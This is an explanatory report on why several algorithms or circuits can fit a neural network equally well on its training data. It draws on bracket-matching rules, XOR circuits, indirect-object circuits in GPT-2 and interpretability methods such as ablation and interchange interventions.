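# When several algorithms fit a neural network equally well on its training distribution

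## What does it mean for two algorithms to fit a network equally well?

A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of simple units. Its weights, a large set of adjustable numbers, determine its output for each input. A training procedure starts the weights at random values, runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights step by step to reduce its errors. The trained network can be very accurate and still hard to understand. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues observe that people specify how such models learn but not what they learn. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover what a network has learned, ideally as a procedure that a person could read and follow.

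Often, more than one algorithm can reproduce a network's outputs equally well on its training distribution, which is the range of inputs of the kind supplied in training, together with how often each occurs. These algorithms may still predict different outputs on other kinds of input, which are called off-distribution.

A candidate algorithm is a human-readable procedure that someone proposes as an account of what a network computes and how. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) represents a candidate as a graph in which input nodes feed inner nodes, which hold intermediate results and feed the output nodes. The inner nodes make the candidate a claim about how the network computes its outputs, as well as what those outputs are.

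### Two rules for strings of brackets

A small example shows the problem without the complications of natural language. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to label strings of round brackets as true or false. They considered two rules. For a string of n brackets, let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols.

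- EQUAL-COUNT accepts the string if o(n) = c(n).
- NESTED accepts it if o(n) = c(n) and also o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n, so that no bracket closes before its partner has opened.

Every string that passes NESTED also passes EQUAL-COUNT, but some strings pass only EQUAL-COUNT. The 2⁶ = 64 strings of length 6 therefore fall into three groups.

| Strings of length 6 | Number | Example | EQUAL-COUNT | NESTED |
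|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal counts, properly nested | 5 | `(()())` | accepts | accepts |
| Equal counts, badly nested | 15 | `())(()` | accepts | rejects |
| Unequal counts | 44 | `(((())` | rejects | rejects |

The 20 strings with equal counts are the ways of choosing three positions out of six for the opening brackets. In each one that breaks the nesting rule, closing brackets outnumber opening ones at some point. Flipping every bracket after the first such point, from opening to closing or the reverse, always gives a string with two opening brackets and four closing ones. Each string with two opening and four closing brackets arises exactly once, because flipping the same brackets again restores the original. There are 15 ways to place two opening brackets in six positions, so 15 strings separate the rules and 5 pass both. The share of equal-count strings that nest falls as strings get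 longer. At length 20, 184,756 strings have equal counts and only 16,796 of them nest.

Li and colleagues deliberately left the separating strings out of training. Half of their million training strings passed both rules and half failed both. Because the two rules give the same label to every training string, the two hypothetical networks have the same accuracy. They also have the same penalty, the quantity that training tries to reduce, provided that they give their answers with equal confidence. Adding more strings of the same kind would not separate the networks, because each string would add the same amount to both scores.

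The data therefore cannot favour either rule. The number of layers, the random starting weights or a penalty on large weights can still affect which one a network learns. The networks that Li and colleagues trained did not all learn the same rule.

There are many more candidates than these two. Fixing the labels of the other 49 strings of length 6 leaves 15 free, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible labellings. Most have no short description, but some do. For example, the rule "the counts are equal and the first bracket is an opening one" accepts five of the 15.

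### How far two good fits can differ

For two candidates A and B, the disagreement set is the set of inputs on which their outputs differ:

D(A, B) = {x : A(x) ≠ B(x)}.

The two bracket rules disagree on 15 strings of length 6, shown in the middle row of the table. A discriminating input is one that an experimenter picks from the inputs on which two candidates disagree and runs through the network. With a yes-or-no output, each run contradicts exactly one of the two candidates on that input. With more possible outputs, it may contradict both.

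A good fit on the training distribution does limit disagreement, but only there. Call the network N and the training distribution P. Suppose that A gives the network's output on all but a share e of P, and that B does as well, though perhaps with its errors in other places. Wherever A and B differ, N cannot agree with both, so at least one of them is wrong about N on that input. The disagreement set thus lies inside the errors of A and the errors of B taken together, and

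P(D(A, B)) ≤ P(A ≠ N) + P(B ≠ N) ≤ 2e.

Two algorithms that each match the network on 99% of the training distribution can differ from each other on at most 2% of it. They differ on the full 2% when they never err on the same input.

The inequality also limits how well two rules can both fit a network when they disagree with each other. If all 64 strings of length 6 were equally likely, EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED would differ on 15/64 of the distribution, or about 23%. Whatever the network does, at least one of the rules must then be wrong about it on at least 15/128 of the strings, or about 12%. Both rules can fit perfectly only on a distribution that gives those 15 strings zero probability.

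If a new distribution only changes how often the training inputs occur, and no input becomes more than k times as common, the two candidates can differ on at most a fraction 2ke of the new distribution. There is no such bound for inputs that the training distribution never produces, and even two candidates with e = 0 may differ on every one of them.

### Identifiability

Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) gives the textbook definition, that a parameter θ is identifiable if the mapping θ ↦ P_θ from θ to the distribution of the data is one-to-one. The paper traces the word to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 distinguished the problems caused by small samples from the limits that remain even with infinitely many observations.

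Suppose a scale shows only the combined weight of two parcels. Repeated weighing can determine the total as precisely as anyone likes, but not the weight of either parcel, so only the total is identifiable. The separate weights could be any pair that adds up to that total, and Basse and Bojinov call the set of such pairs the identification region. *Hypothesis Testing over Observable Regimes in Singular Models* (2026) calls two parameter values observationally equivalent if they yield the same distribution of data.

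The bracket rules are an example. The unknown is the rule, and the data are labelled strings from the training distribution. EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED produce the same distribution of labelled strings, so the mapping from rules to distributions is not one-to-one, and both rules are in the identification region. If even one badly nested string with equal counts had positive probability, the two rules would produce different distributions and could not both be in the region.

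*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of identifiability to explanations of networks. In the paper, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards for validity. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit the available evidence and meet the standards in use.

Identifiability therefore depends on the kind of evidence available, and interpretability researchers have more evidence than the scale's owner does. They can run the network on any string, whether or not training included it, and they can inspect and change its internal computations.

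### Circuits, ablation and faithfulness

The usual way to study how a network works internally is to look for a circuit, a subset of its components and connections proposed as responsible for a behaviour. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues treat the network as a graph. Its nodes are typically whole blocks of units or attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in a text, and its edges carry information from one node to another. A circuit identifies only which parts are involved, so someone still has to work out what they compute to describe the algorithm.

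Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it. To ablate a component is to replace its contribution with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on some other input (resampling). If the network's output hardly changes, the ablated components did not matter much for that behaviour on those inputs.

Faithfulness is the score that comes out of this: how closely the circuit, or a candidate algorithm, reproduces the full network's behaviour on a stated set of inputs. Méloux and colleagues use a plain version, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the network give different outputs, which they call circuit error. Mueller and colleagues use a ratio,

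f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m measures how strongly the output favours one answer over another, C is the circuit, N the full network and ∅ the network with every component ablated. If the margin is 4 for the full network, 0 for the empty one and 3 for the circuit, then f = 0.75.

Circuit error is a share of inputs, so the 2e bound applies to it directly. Two circuits with an error of 1% each disagree with one another on at most 2% of the inputs tested. The bound does not apply directly to the ratio f, which is based on margins. When researchers average margins over many inputs, a circuit whose margins are too large on some inputs and too small on others can still score close to 1, so two circuits with f = 0.99 may disagree on far more than 2% of inputs.

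Mueller and colleagues remark that faithfulness is often defined ad hoc. Some researchers use the word for capturing the parts of a network that improve performance, others for capturing every part that has an effect, good or bad. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) adopts a more demanding definition, which is how accurately an explanation represents the model's true reasoning process. People would like to know this, but experiments can only score the narrower sense of whether an explanation matches the model's behaviour on stated inputs.

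Even the narrower score depends on the kind of ablation. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size and checked whether the one with higher faithfulness also did better on held-out behaviour. On one task, the score ranked the wrong circuit higher in 4.5% of pairs when resampled values replaced the missing parts, 9.9% when the average did, and 18.2% when zero did. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), a study of pre-trained language models, zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. A claim that two circuits fit equally well therefore needs to specify the inputs, the score and the ablation.

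### Swapping activations between inputs

Ablation shows which parts of a network matter, but testing whether a part plays a particular role in an algorithm takes a more specific experiment, called an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the base, while setting some of its internal activations (the numbers its units produce) to the values they take on another input, the source. The experimenter then makes the corresponding swap in the candidate algorithm and compares the two outputs.

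Making the same swap in the network and the candidate requires an alignment map, which specifies which activations stand for which variable of the candidate. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the candidate give the same output. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) calls a measure of this kind "faithfulness".

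Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, work through a case small enough to check by hand. The task is "p and q": output true only if both inputs are true. (The last step of NESTED has the same form, since the counts must match and no prefix may have too many closing brackets.) The candidate algorithm copies p into a variable V₁ and q into V₂, then outputs true if both are true. The network has two hidden units. With 1 for true and 0 for false, they compute

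h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and the network outputs true if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. For the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) the sum is 0, 0.60, 1.28 and 1.88, so the network is right every time.

The obvious alignment map pairs h₁ with V₁ and h₂ with V₂. With (0,1) as base and (1,1) as source, swapping the first variable makes V₁ true in the algorithm while V₂ stays true, so the output should be true. In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94. Their sum, 1.54, is below the threshold, so the network outputs false. The same swap across all 16 combinations of base and source gives 15 matches and this one failure. The IIA is therefore about 94%, even though the network makes no mistakes on ordinary inputs.

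The map is wrong because the two hidden units hold p and q in a coordinate system tilted by 20 degrees. Geiger and colleagues rotate the pair (h₁, h₂) back by that angle and let the rotated coordinates stand for V₁ and V₂. Every swap then gives the correct result. An IIA therefore depends on the network, the candidate and the alignment map, and a poor score may only mean that someone chose the wrong map. Sutter and colleagues allow the map to be any reversible transformation of a layer's activations, of which a rotation is a simple case.

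Ordinary accuracy is a special case of IIA. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) points out that when base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the score only counts matching outputs. Letting them differ allows many more tests. One of the paper's examples has four slots, each filled by one of three shapes, which gives 81 inputs but 81² = 6,561 combinations of base and source for each inner variable. In larger networks, researchers sample the combinations. If they draw both base and source from the training distribution, a perfect IIA still only shows a fit on familiar inputs, and two candidate algorithms can both have a perfect score but differ on other inputs.

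### Three ways to be rivals

Explanations of one network can conflict in their outputs, in their steps or in their location.

Rivals that differ in output give different answers on at least one input, as EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED do on `())(()`. The rest of this report is mainly about these rivals. Their disagreement matters for predicting what the network will do next, and running the network on an input where they disagree tests them directly.

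Other rival algorithms give the same output on every input and differ only in their steps. At least two natural procedures solve NESTED. One reads from left to right, adds 1 for each opening bracket, subtracts 1 for each closing bracket, and rejects if the total ever drops below zero or ends above it. Another repeatedly deletes any adjacent pair `()` and accepts if nothing is left. They accept the same strings, so their disagreement set is empty and no input can distinguish them by output.

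Internal evidence may still distinguish two algorithms whose outputs match. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents an extreme case with two separate systems, a four-unit network with feedback loops and a simple chain without any. At a fixed delay, their outputs have identical probability distributions, so no number of trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay can tell them apart. Recording from one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the correct system in about 17 trials.

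In the remaining kind of conflict, two proposals agree on the algorithm but disagree about where in the network it runs. For example, two researchers may find the running total of brackets in different groups of units. Méloux and colleagues count such proposals as incompatible because they describe different internal pathways from input to output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally distinct circuits with identical functions in Pythia, a family of openly available language models, at sizes up to 1.4 billion parameters.

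The boundaries between these conflicts depend on which inputs count. The networks of Li and colleagues take at most 40 brackets, so a perfect counter and a counter that fails beyond 50 give the same output on every input those networks can process, although the two procedures differ on longer inputs. Two circuits that look like the same algorithm in two places may also differ in output. With everything outside it ablated, each circuit is a function that can be run on any input, and the two may diverge on inputs that nobody used to find them.

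When several explanations have survived every test so far, one of them may be right without anyone yet knowing which. This is ignorance, like not knowing a network's output on `())(()` because nobody has run it, even though that output is definite. Indeterminacy is the stronger claim that no fact, known or unknown, makes one of the explanations the right one. Better evidence can cure ignorance, but it can't show which explanation is right if no such fact exists.

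## How many explanations of one network pass the usual tests?

In a network with only a few units, researchers can list every explanation that passes the usual tests. Méloux and colleagues did this for networks trained to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

They tried both common strategies. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the whole network's outputs, and then work out what each unit in it computes. The second is to write down a candidate algorithm and then look for activations that could represent its variables.

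The main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. Méloux and colleagues started with circuits. They ran every possible circuit on its own, with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that computed XOR without error. For each of these, they then listed, layer by layer, the logic gates (true-or-false operations such as AND and OR) that fitted each unit's activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 complete interpretations each, or 45,543 in all.

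A search that started from algorithms, using only two formulas for XOR, found 159 alignment maps with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. This count excludes maps that only covered a narrower range of activations than another map did. Each formula had at least one of the 159 maps.

### Where the readings come from

For a similar network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of a single sparse circuit. The list shows two sources of ambiguity.

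How a unit is interpreted depends partly on which activation value is chosen to separate 0 from 1. One unit in the first hidden layer has its highest activation when both inputs are false, a lower one when one input is true, and its lowest when both are true. With the cut at −0.003, the unit is a NAND gate, which is false only when both inputs are true. Raising the cut to 0.321 makes it a NOR gate, which is true only when both inputs are false.

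The other source is combinations that never occur. In some of the readings, the output unit depends on two earlier units, p and q, which take only three of their four possible joint values:

| Inputs to the network | p | q | Rule "not p" | Rule "q and not p" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both false | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One true | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both true | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never occurs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

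Both rules give XOR on every real input, so both pass.

The NAND and NOR labels hardly conflict, because the unit has three levels and each label correctly describes one way of dividing them. The two rules for the output unit do differ on what the unit would do if p and q were both 0. An experimenter could test this by forcing both to 0 and observing the output unit.

Counting the rival formulas also overstates how different some of them are. Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas for XOR on this network, and four had valid maps. Two of the four are "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))". The second is the first with its parts negated, and it fits the same units. Even so, each formula has two possible locations, because either of two units can hold "A or B" or its negation.

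### Larger networks and harder tasks

The number of explanations rises steeply with network size. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of readings found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of maps found by starting from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one map, and none had exactly one reading. The circuit figures are undercounts because the search skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network's components.

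Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity for each gate. The decline stopped at about four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs lowered the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the total number of readings from 107,000 to 285,000.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones in the MNIST dataset. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, it can combine with each of these, so the full network has at least 3,209.

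### Which of these rivals could an input separate?

No input can distinguish the formulas, because every formula for XOR gives the same answer on all four possible inputs. The gate readings of a single circuit are just as hard to tell apart, since they all describe the same circuit.

The circuits themselves are different. Each one is a function of real numbers, so an experimenter can run it on inputs between 0 and 1, where XOR has no correct answer. Two functions show how much room there is for disagreement:

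f(x, y) = |x − y|

g(x, y) = x + y − 2·max(0, x + y − 1)

A network can compute either one on this range with two hidden units of the common kind that output max(0, z).

| (x, y) | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0 | 0.2 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1 |

Inside the square with these four corners, g exceeds f by twice the distance from (x, y) to the nearest side. The functions agree along the edge of the square and differ everywhere inside it. If outputs above 0.5 count as true, they give different labels on half of the square's area. Adding a little noise to the corner inputs would not reveal these different labels. At (0.1, 0.1), for example, f outputs 0 and g outputs 0.2, and both count as false.

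Two of the 85 perfect circuits could differ in the same way. All 85 have zero error on XOR, but comparing their outputs with the full network's at (0.5, 0.5) might rule some out.

### Two circuits for one task in GPT-2

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so Chen, Jin and colleagues (*All Circuits Lead to Rome*, 2026) searched for circuits that were as different from each other as possible. They mainly used GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer language model, and a standard task, indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "Then, Brian and Justin had a long argument. Afterwards Brian said to", and the right continuation is "Justin". A circuit gets the prompt right if it gives "Justin" a higher probability than "Brian".

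Their search method learns a number l for every edge in the network, which controls how likely the edge is to stay in the circuit. It adjusts all these numbers together to reduce a total penalty. Chen and colleagues added a term for overlap:

L = L_fidelity + λ₁·L_sparsity + λ₂·L_completeness + λ₃·L_overlap

The first three terms penalise wrong answers, large circuits, and circuits that leave behind enough of the network to do the task without them. The new term is

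L_overlap = (1/|E|) · Σ σ(l_e), summed over the edges e of an earlier circuit,

where |E| is the number of edges in the network and σ(l_e), a number between 0 and 1, rises with the chance of keeping edge e. Each further search thus pays a price for reusing edges.

The method produced two circuits, A with 1,158 and B with 1,289 out of roughly 32,500 edges. Each scored 100% on IOI with all edges outside it set to zero. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either circuit. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46. On other tests of grammar and code completion, pairs of circuits scored above 91% and overlapped by 5% to 11%.

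How different the circuits look depends on whether one counts components or the connections between them. A and B share 64% of their nodes, so they mostly connect the same attention heads and MLP blocks (the other main building block of these models) in different ways. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components overlap heavily even between unrelated tasks.

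Chen and colleagues then found twenty circuits for IOI, with an average accuracy of 99.6%. Together these covered 7,382 edges, of which only 11 were in all twenty. Yet a core of 11 edges that remained after repeated intersection scored over 90% on its own.

### Three edges that do most of the task

Within this core, Chen and colleagues found three edges that scored 86.7% by themselves. The edges form a chain from the input words to the first MLP block, then to one attention head in the eleventh layer, then to the output.

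Chen and colleagues argue that even this core is not essential. Deleting any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but deleting any two reduced it to about 31%. This is puzzling, since removing one edge from a chain already stops anything from passing along it.

The three edges mattered more to the circuits than to the full model. Removing them from the existing circuits cut average accuracy to 52.3%, and a search for circuits without them found none with accuracy above 80% on the whole task. Chen and colleagues found good circuits without the edges only when they split the prompts by the order of the names. The split makes the task easier because the answer is always the first name mentioned in one order and the second in the other, so a circuit for a single order could succeed by using position alone.

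The three-edge circuit may also use a simpler algorithm than the full model. An attention head normally weights each word using signals called queries and keys. The three-edge circuit leaves these out, so the head gives every word equal weight, and its output depends mainly on which words occur and how often. In every IOI prompt the wrong name occurs twice and the right one once, so favouring the rarer name is enough to get the right answer.

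A prompt that mentioned Justin three times before "Brian said to" would test this. A circuit that favours the rarer name would choose "Brian", but a procedure that tracks who is speaking would still choose "Justin".

### Why there might be many circuits

Chen and colleagues offer a counting argument for why circuits with little overlap can give the same result. They assume that the effects of edges on the output roughly add up, and they count outputs within some small distance of each other as the same. The number of possible circuits grows exponentially with the number of edges, and once it exceeds the number of distinguishable outputs, at least two circuits must give the same result. A further count shows when some such pair must also have little overlap. If the model's top answer scores well above the others, the small remaining differences in output do not change that answer.

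The guarantee is narrow, however, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem. The proof allows for at least 2^D distinguishable results, where D is the number of prompts multiplied by the number of output scores per prompt. By its count, a model with the dimensions of GPT-2 small has 156 edges and so at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. With 156 prompts or more, the proof no longer guarantees that two circuits give the same result. It also shows only that two circuits match each other and assumes that they match the full model.

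### When analysts make different choices

Chen and colleagues set out to find different circuits. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much circuits vary between analysts who make different reasonable choices. Mahale also studied GPT-2 small on the IOI task. He varied seven settings, including the search method, the kind of ablation and the score, and took every option from published code. He registered the analysis plan before running the main experiment.

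Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the chosen threshold. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers were responsible and how many components were involved, the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Two combinations picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, at 41.1%, was that many components in the early layers were responsible. The next, at 28.5%, was that a few components in the late layers were responsible. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges.

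Much of this variation comes from the circuits' different sizes. When the circuits were the same size and the statement named only the layers involved, the answer changed in 27.1% of pairs, compared with 38.2% for random circuits.

Mahale also checked whether the circuits were interchangeable, by comparing which prompts each one got right. Pairs agreed on 60.3% of prompts, but two unrelated circuits with the same accuracies would agree almost as often. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.015, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not one mechanism described in different ways.

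Many of the circuits fit poorly, though. A third had only 10 edges, and average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on size. The study therefore shows that routine choices lead to conflicting explanations, which is a weaker result than finding thousands that fit equally well. Still, kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, so even the more accurate circuits tended to fail on different prompts.

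### Small groups of neurons and the model's confidence

Researchers can again search exhaustively if they fix a small group of neurons in advance. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports such a search in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. It used questions that take two steps to answer, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where a model has to get from the film to Simba and then from Simba to Scar.

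For each question, the experimenter chose 12 neurons and set them to the values they take when the model is asked only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, here "Simba", to the correct one. Changing 12 random neurons in the same way never had this effect. Using values from an unrelated question also greatly reduced the preference for the correct answer, so part of the effect is general disruption.

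The experimenter then tested all 4,096 subsets of each 12-neuron group. The full group was rarely needed to change the model's preferred answer. For the Lion King question, four neurons were enough in one model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

Such alternatives were more common when the model was less confident, as measured by the margin between the correct answer's score and the intermediate answer's. Separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of 13 with a larger margin. This finding is tentative because the experimenter chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results.

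Two separate subsets of neurons that each change the answer may just be parts of one sum, since the neurons' effects roughly add up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2, any five neurons push it below zero, and the 12 contain two separate groups of five. If the margin is 4, it takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine share at least six. The mechanism is the same in both cases, but only the first has two separate subsets that each change the answer.

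The subsets were interchangeable in a limited sense. Their ranking by effect barely changed when the experimenter reworded the question (correlations of 0.97 to 0.98), but the same neurons had little effect on other questions.

### Preferring the smallest circuit

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows that "smallest" can mean several things when we choose among circuits by taking the smallest one that works. In the paper's example, six components compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁⊕x₂, x₁⊕x₂ and 0, where ⊕ stands for XOR. The network combines all six by XOR, and everything after the first component cancels, so the output is x₂.

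| Kind of minimal circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks it | Components 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller circuit inside it works | 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit anywhere works | 1 |

Only component 1 meets the last standard, but five circuits meet the standard above it: component 1 alone, and each pairing of 2 or 3 with 4 or 5. The usual greedy searches, which delete one component at a time, guarantee only circuits that meet the weaker standards.

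Even the smallest circuit can misrepresent the full network. It omits component 2, even though deleting that component from the full network changes the output from x₂ to x₁⊕x₂. The same problem arises in GPT-2, where someone who prefers small circuits and accepts 86.7% accuracy would choose the three-edge chain, although the full model hardly needs any one of those edges.

Sparsity did not single out one explanation either in the experiments of Méloux and colleagues. They ask why one extra node should be a reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. Choosing one circuit also doesn't settle how to interpret it, since the sparse circuit had 24 interpretations.

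Training a network to be sparse seems to make it only slightly more likely to have a unique circuit. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports that, in small networks trained on logic tasks, methods that encourage sparsity correlated only weakly with having a unique circuit. Wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits.

### Stricter tests

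Another response is to raise the standard. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for every internal state of the network and justify each component it leaves out.

Hadad and colleagues give a precise version for circuits. The circuit C must stay close to the full network N on every input near the test inputs, as well as on the test inputs themselves:

‖C(z) − N(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z within a distance ε of a test input.

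This would help with the XOR pair. Suppose the network computes f and a circuit computes g. If each coordinate can move by up to ε from a corner, the outputs differ by up to 2ε, so the test rejects the circuit whenever 2ε is greater than δ. A second standard requires the circuit to keep matching the network when the components outside the circuit take any values they could reach on a range of inputs. Hadad and colleagues used verification software to certify circuits in image networks against such standards. They report that tiny changes to the input can break circuits found by ordinary sampling.

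Chen and colleagues have some evidence that stricter matching also narrows the range of circuits that pass in language models. They used another search method. When circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 34.0%. When circuits only had to choose the right name, the least similar pair overlapped by 6.4%. Several circuits still met the stricter requirement. Chen and colleagues also could not add their overlap penalty to this method, so a search that penalized overlap might find less similar circuits.

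Competing interpretations of the same circuit have the same outputs by definition, so distinguishing between them requires intervening on the units inside the circuit rather than testing its outputs more strictly.

### Are the alternatives just backups?

Earlier research on IOI found backup heads in GPT-2, which do little until an experimenter ablates the main heads and then perform much of their function. Other researchers have called this kind of self-repair the hydra effect. If the extra circuits are backups, the model could still have one main mechanism.

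Chen and colleagues reject this account, saying that their circuits are already active when the model runs normally. Their main test shows that a circuit is sufficient when everything else is set to zero, which never happens in normal use. A backup component could also pass this test, so it does not establish that the circuits are normally active.

Another result counts against the idea that circuits A and B are independent backups. Deleting circuit A and keeping the rest of the model reduced accuracy to 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing, even though 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges remained. Circuit B could do the task perfectly when everything else was off, but it could not replace A in the rest of the model. Perhaps B needs the 96 edges it shares with A, or perhaps the remaining parts of the model interfere with it.

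### Different circuits, same algorithm

Two circuits that share few edges may still carry out the same algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) studied networks whose algorithms they knew because they had built them in. They wrote six algorithms to check whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four were based on sorting and two on counting. They made 100 networks for each algorithm, with varying architectures and weights.

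They then scored how hard it was to tell two sets of networks apart by their internal activations. Networks with the same algorithm scored high even though their structures varied widely. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the activations could be used to tell which algorithms were related.

The Pythia circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* are a similar case within single language models. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives examples of the opposite. It tested circuits found for different variants of the same task on each other's inputs, and both circuits passed in only 43 of 136 pairs. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases by counting shared edges, so they have to compare what the circuits do, including on inputs not used to find them.

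## Do explanations that fit familiar inputs hold on new ones?

Researchers usually build an explanation of a network from a sample of inputs and then check it on more inputs of the same kind. On other inputs, the explanation may stop matching the network, or the network may stop doing the task that people trained it for. For example, a network that has learned EQUAL-COUNT when its trainers wanted NESTED gives the wrong answer on `())(()`, but EQUAL-COUNT is still a correct explanation of what the network does.

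Let N be the network, C an explanation that produces outputs (such as a circuit run on its own) and T the correct answers. C matches N on an input x if C(x) = N(x), whether or not either equals T(x). Many experiments report only how often C and N are each correct, but these two accuracies do set a minimum for how often C and N disagree:

P(C ≠ N) ≥ |P(C = T) − P(N = T)|.

If an explanation is correct on 90% of inputs and the network on 70%, their outputs must differ on at least 20%. The explanation's higher accuracy is then evidence against it as a description of the network. Equal accuracies are only weak evidence that the two match, since their errors may fall on different inputs.

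### How a fit to familiar inputs can fail

Many explanations start by discarding the directions in which a layer's activations hardly vary. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, u and v, and the next layer computes u + 5v. On training inputs, u ranges from −10 to 10 while v stays within 0.1 of zero. Dropping v keeps over 99.9% of the variance and changes the result by at most 0.5. If v reaches 4 on a new kind of input, dropping it changes the result by 20.

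Rarely used components cause a similar problem. A component that matters on one input in a thousand barely affects an average score, so a search for a small circuit will probably leave it out. If those inputs make up half of a new distribution, the circuit may be wrong half the time.

The replacement values used in ablation can also hide a network's dependence on a component. Suppose a component outputs 3 on every training input. Replacing that output with its average, also 3, changes nothing, so the component looks unnecessary even if the network would fail without the 3. A circuit that leaves out the component works only with the stored 3, which may be the wrong value for new inputs.

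### A simplified bracket matcher

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on strings of properly nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and nesting up to ten levels deep. The networks had to predict the next symbol, and the test was whether they chose the right type of closing bracket when the matching opening bracket was at least ten positions back.

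The trained networks resembled a known hand-written algorithm. The first layer computes the depth at each position, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. An attention head in the second layer then searches for the most recent bracket at the current depth. To do so, it compares the current position's query, a list of 32 numbers, with a key of the same length for each earlier position.

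Friedman and colleagues simplified this second head in several ways. They used singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the directions in which a set of activations was most spread out, and kept only the first few. Separately, they grouped the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each with the centre of its cluster. Both methods used activations from 1,000 training strings. A further simplification, one-hot attention, used no data and gave all of the head's attention weight to the best-matching position instead of spreading it over several.

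With SVD, four dimensions were enough to reproduce nearly all of the network's predictions on nesting patterns from training. On new patterns, the network remained almost perfect, but the four-dimensional version often gave different answers. Clustering produced a similar gap.

When the simplified versions made errors, they tended to attend to a bracket an even number of positions away from the right one, often two levels too deep or too shallow. The main directions separated odd depths from even ones, but finer differences, such as between depths 4 and 6, seem to have depended on lower-variance directions that the simplified versions had lost.

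However, most of the new patterns were within the training distribution. A string of 32 brackets can nest in about 35 million ways, so almost every new string drawn from that distribution has a pattern that the training set lacks. When Friedman and colleagues sampled such strings, the results were nearly identical to those for long strings with new patterns. The strings with familiar patterns had at most 30 brackets and were much shorter than typical training strings. The four-dimensional version therefore failed on ordinary inputs too, and the check on familiar patterns did not reveal this because it used short strings.

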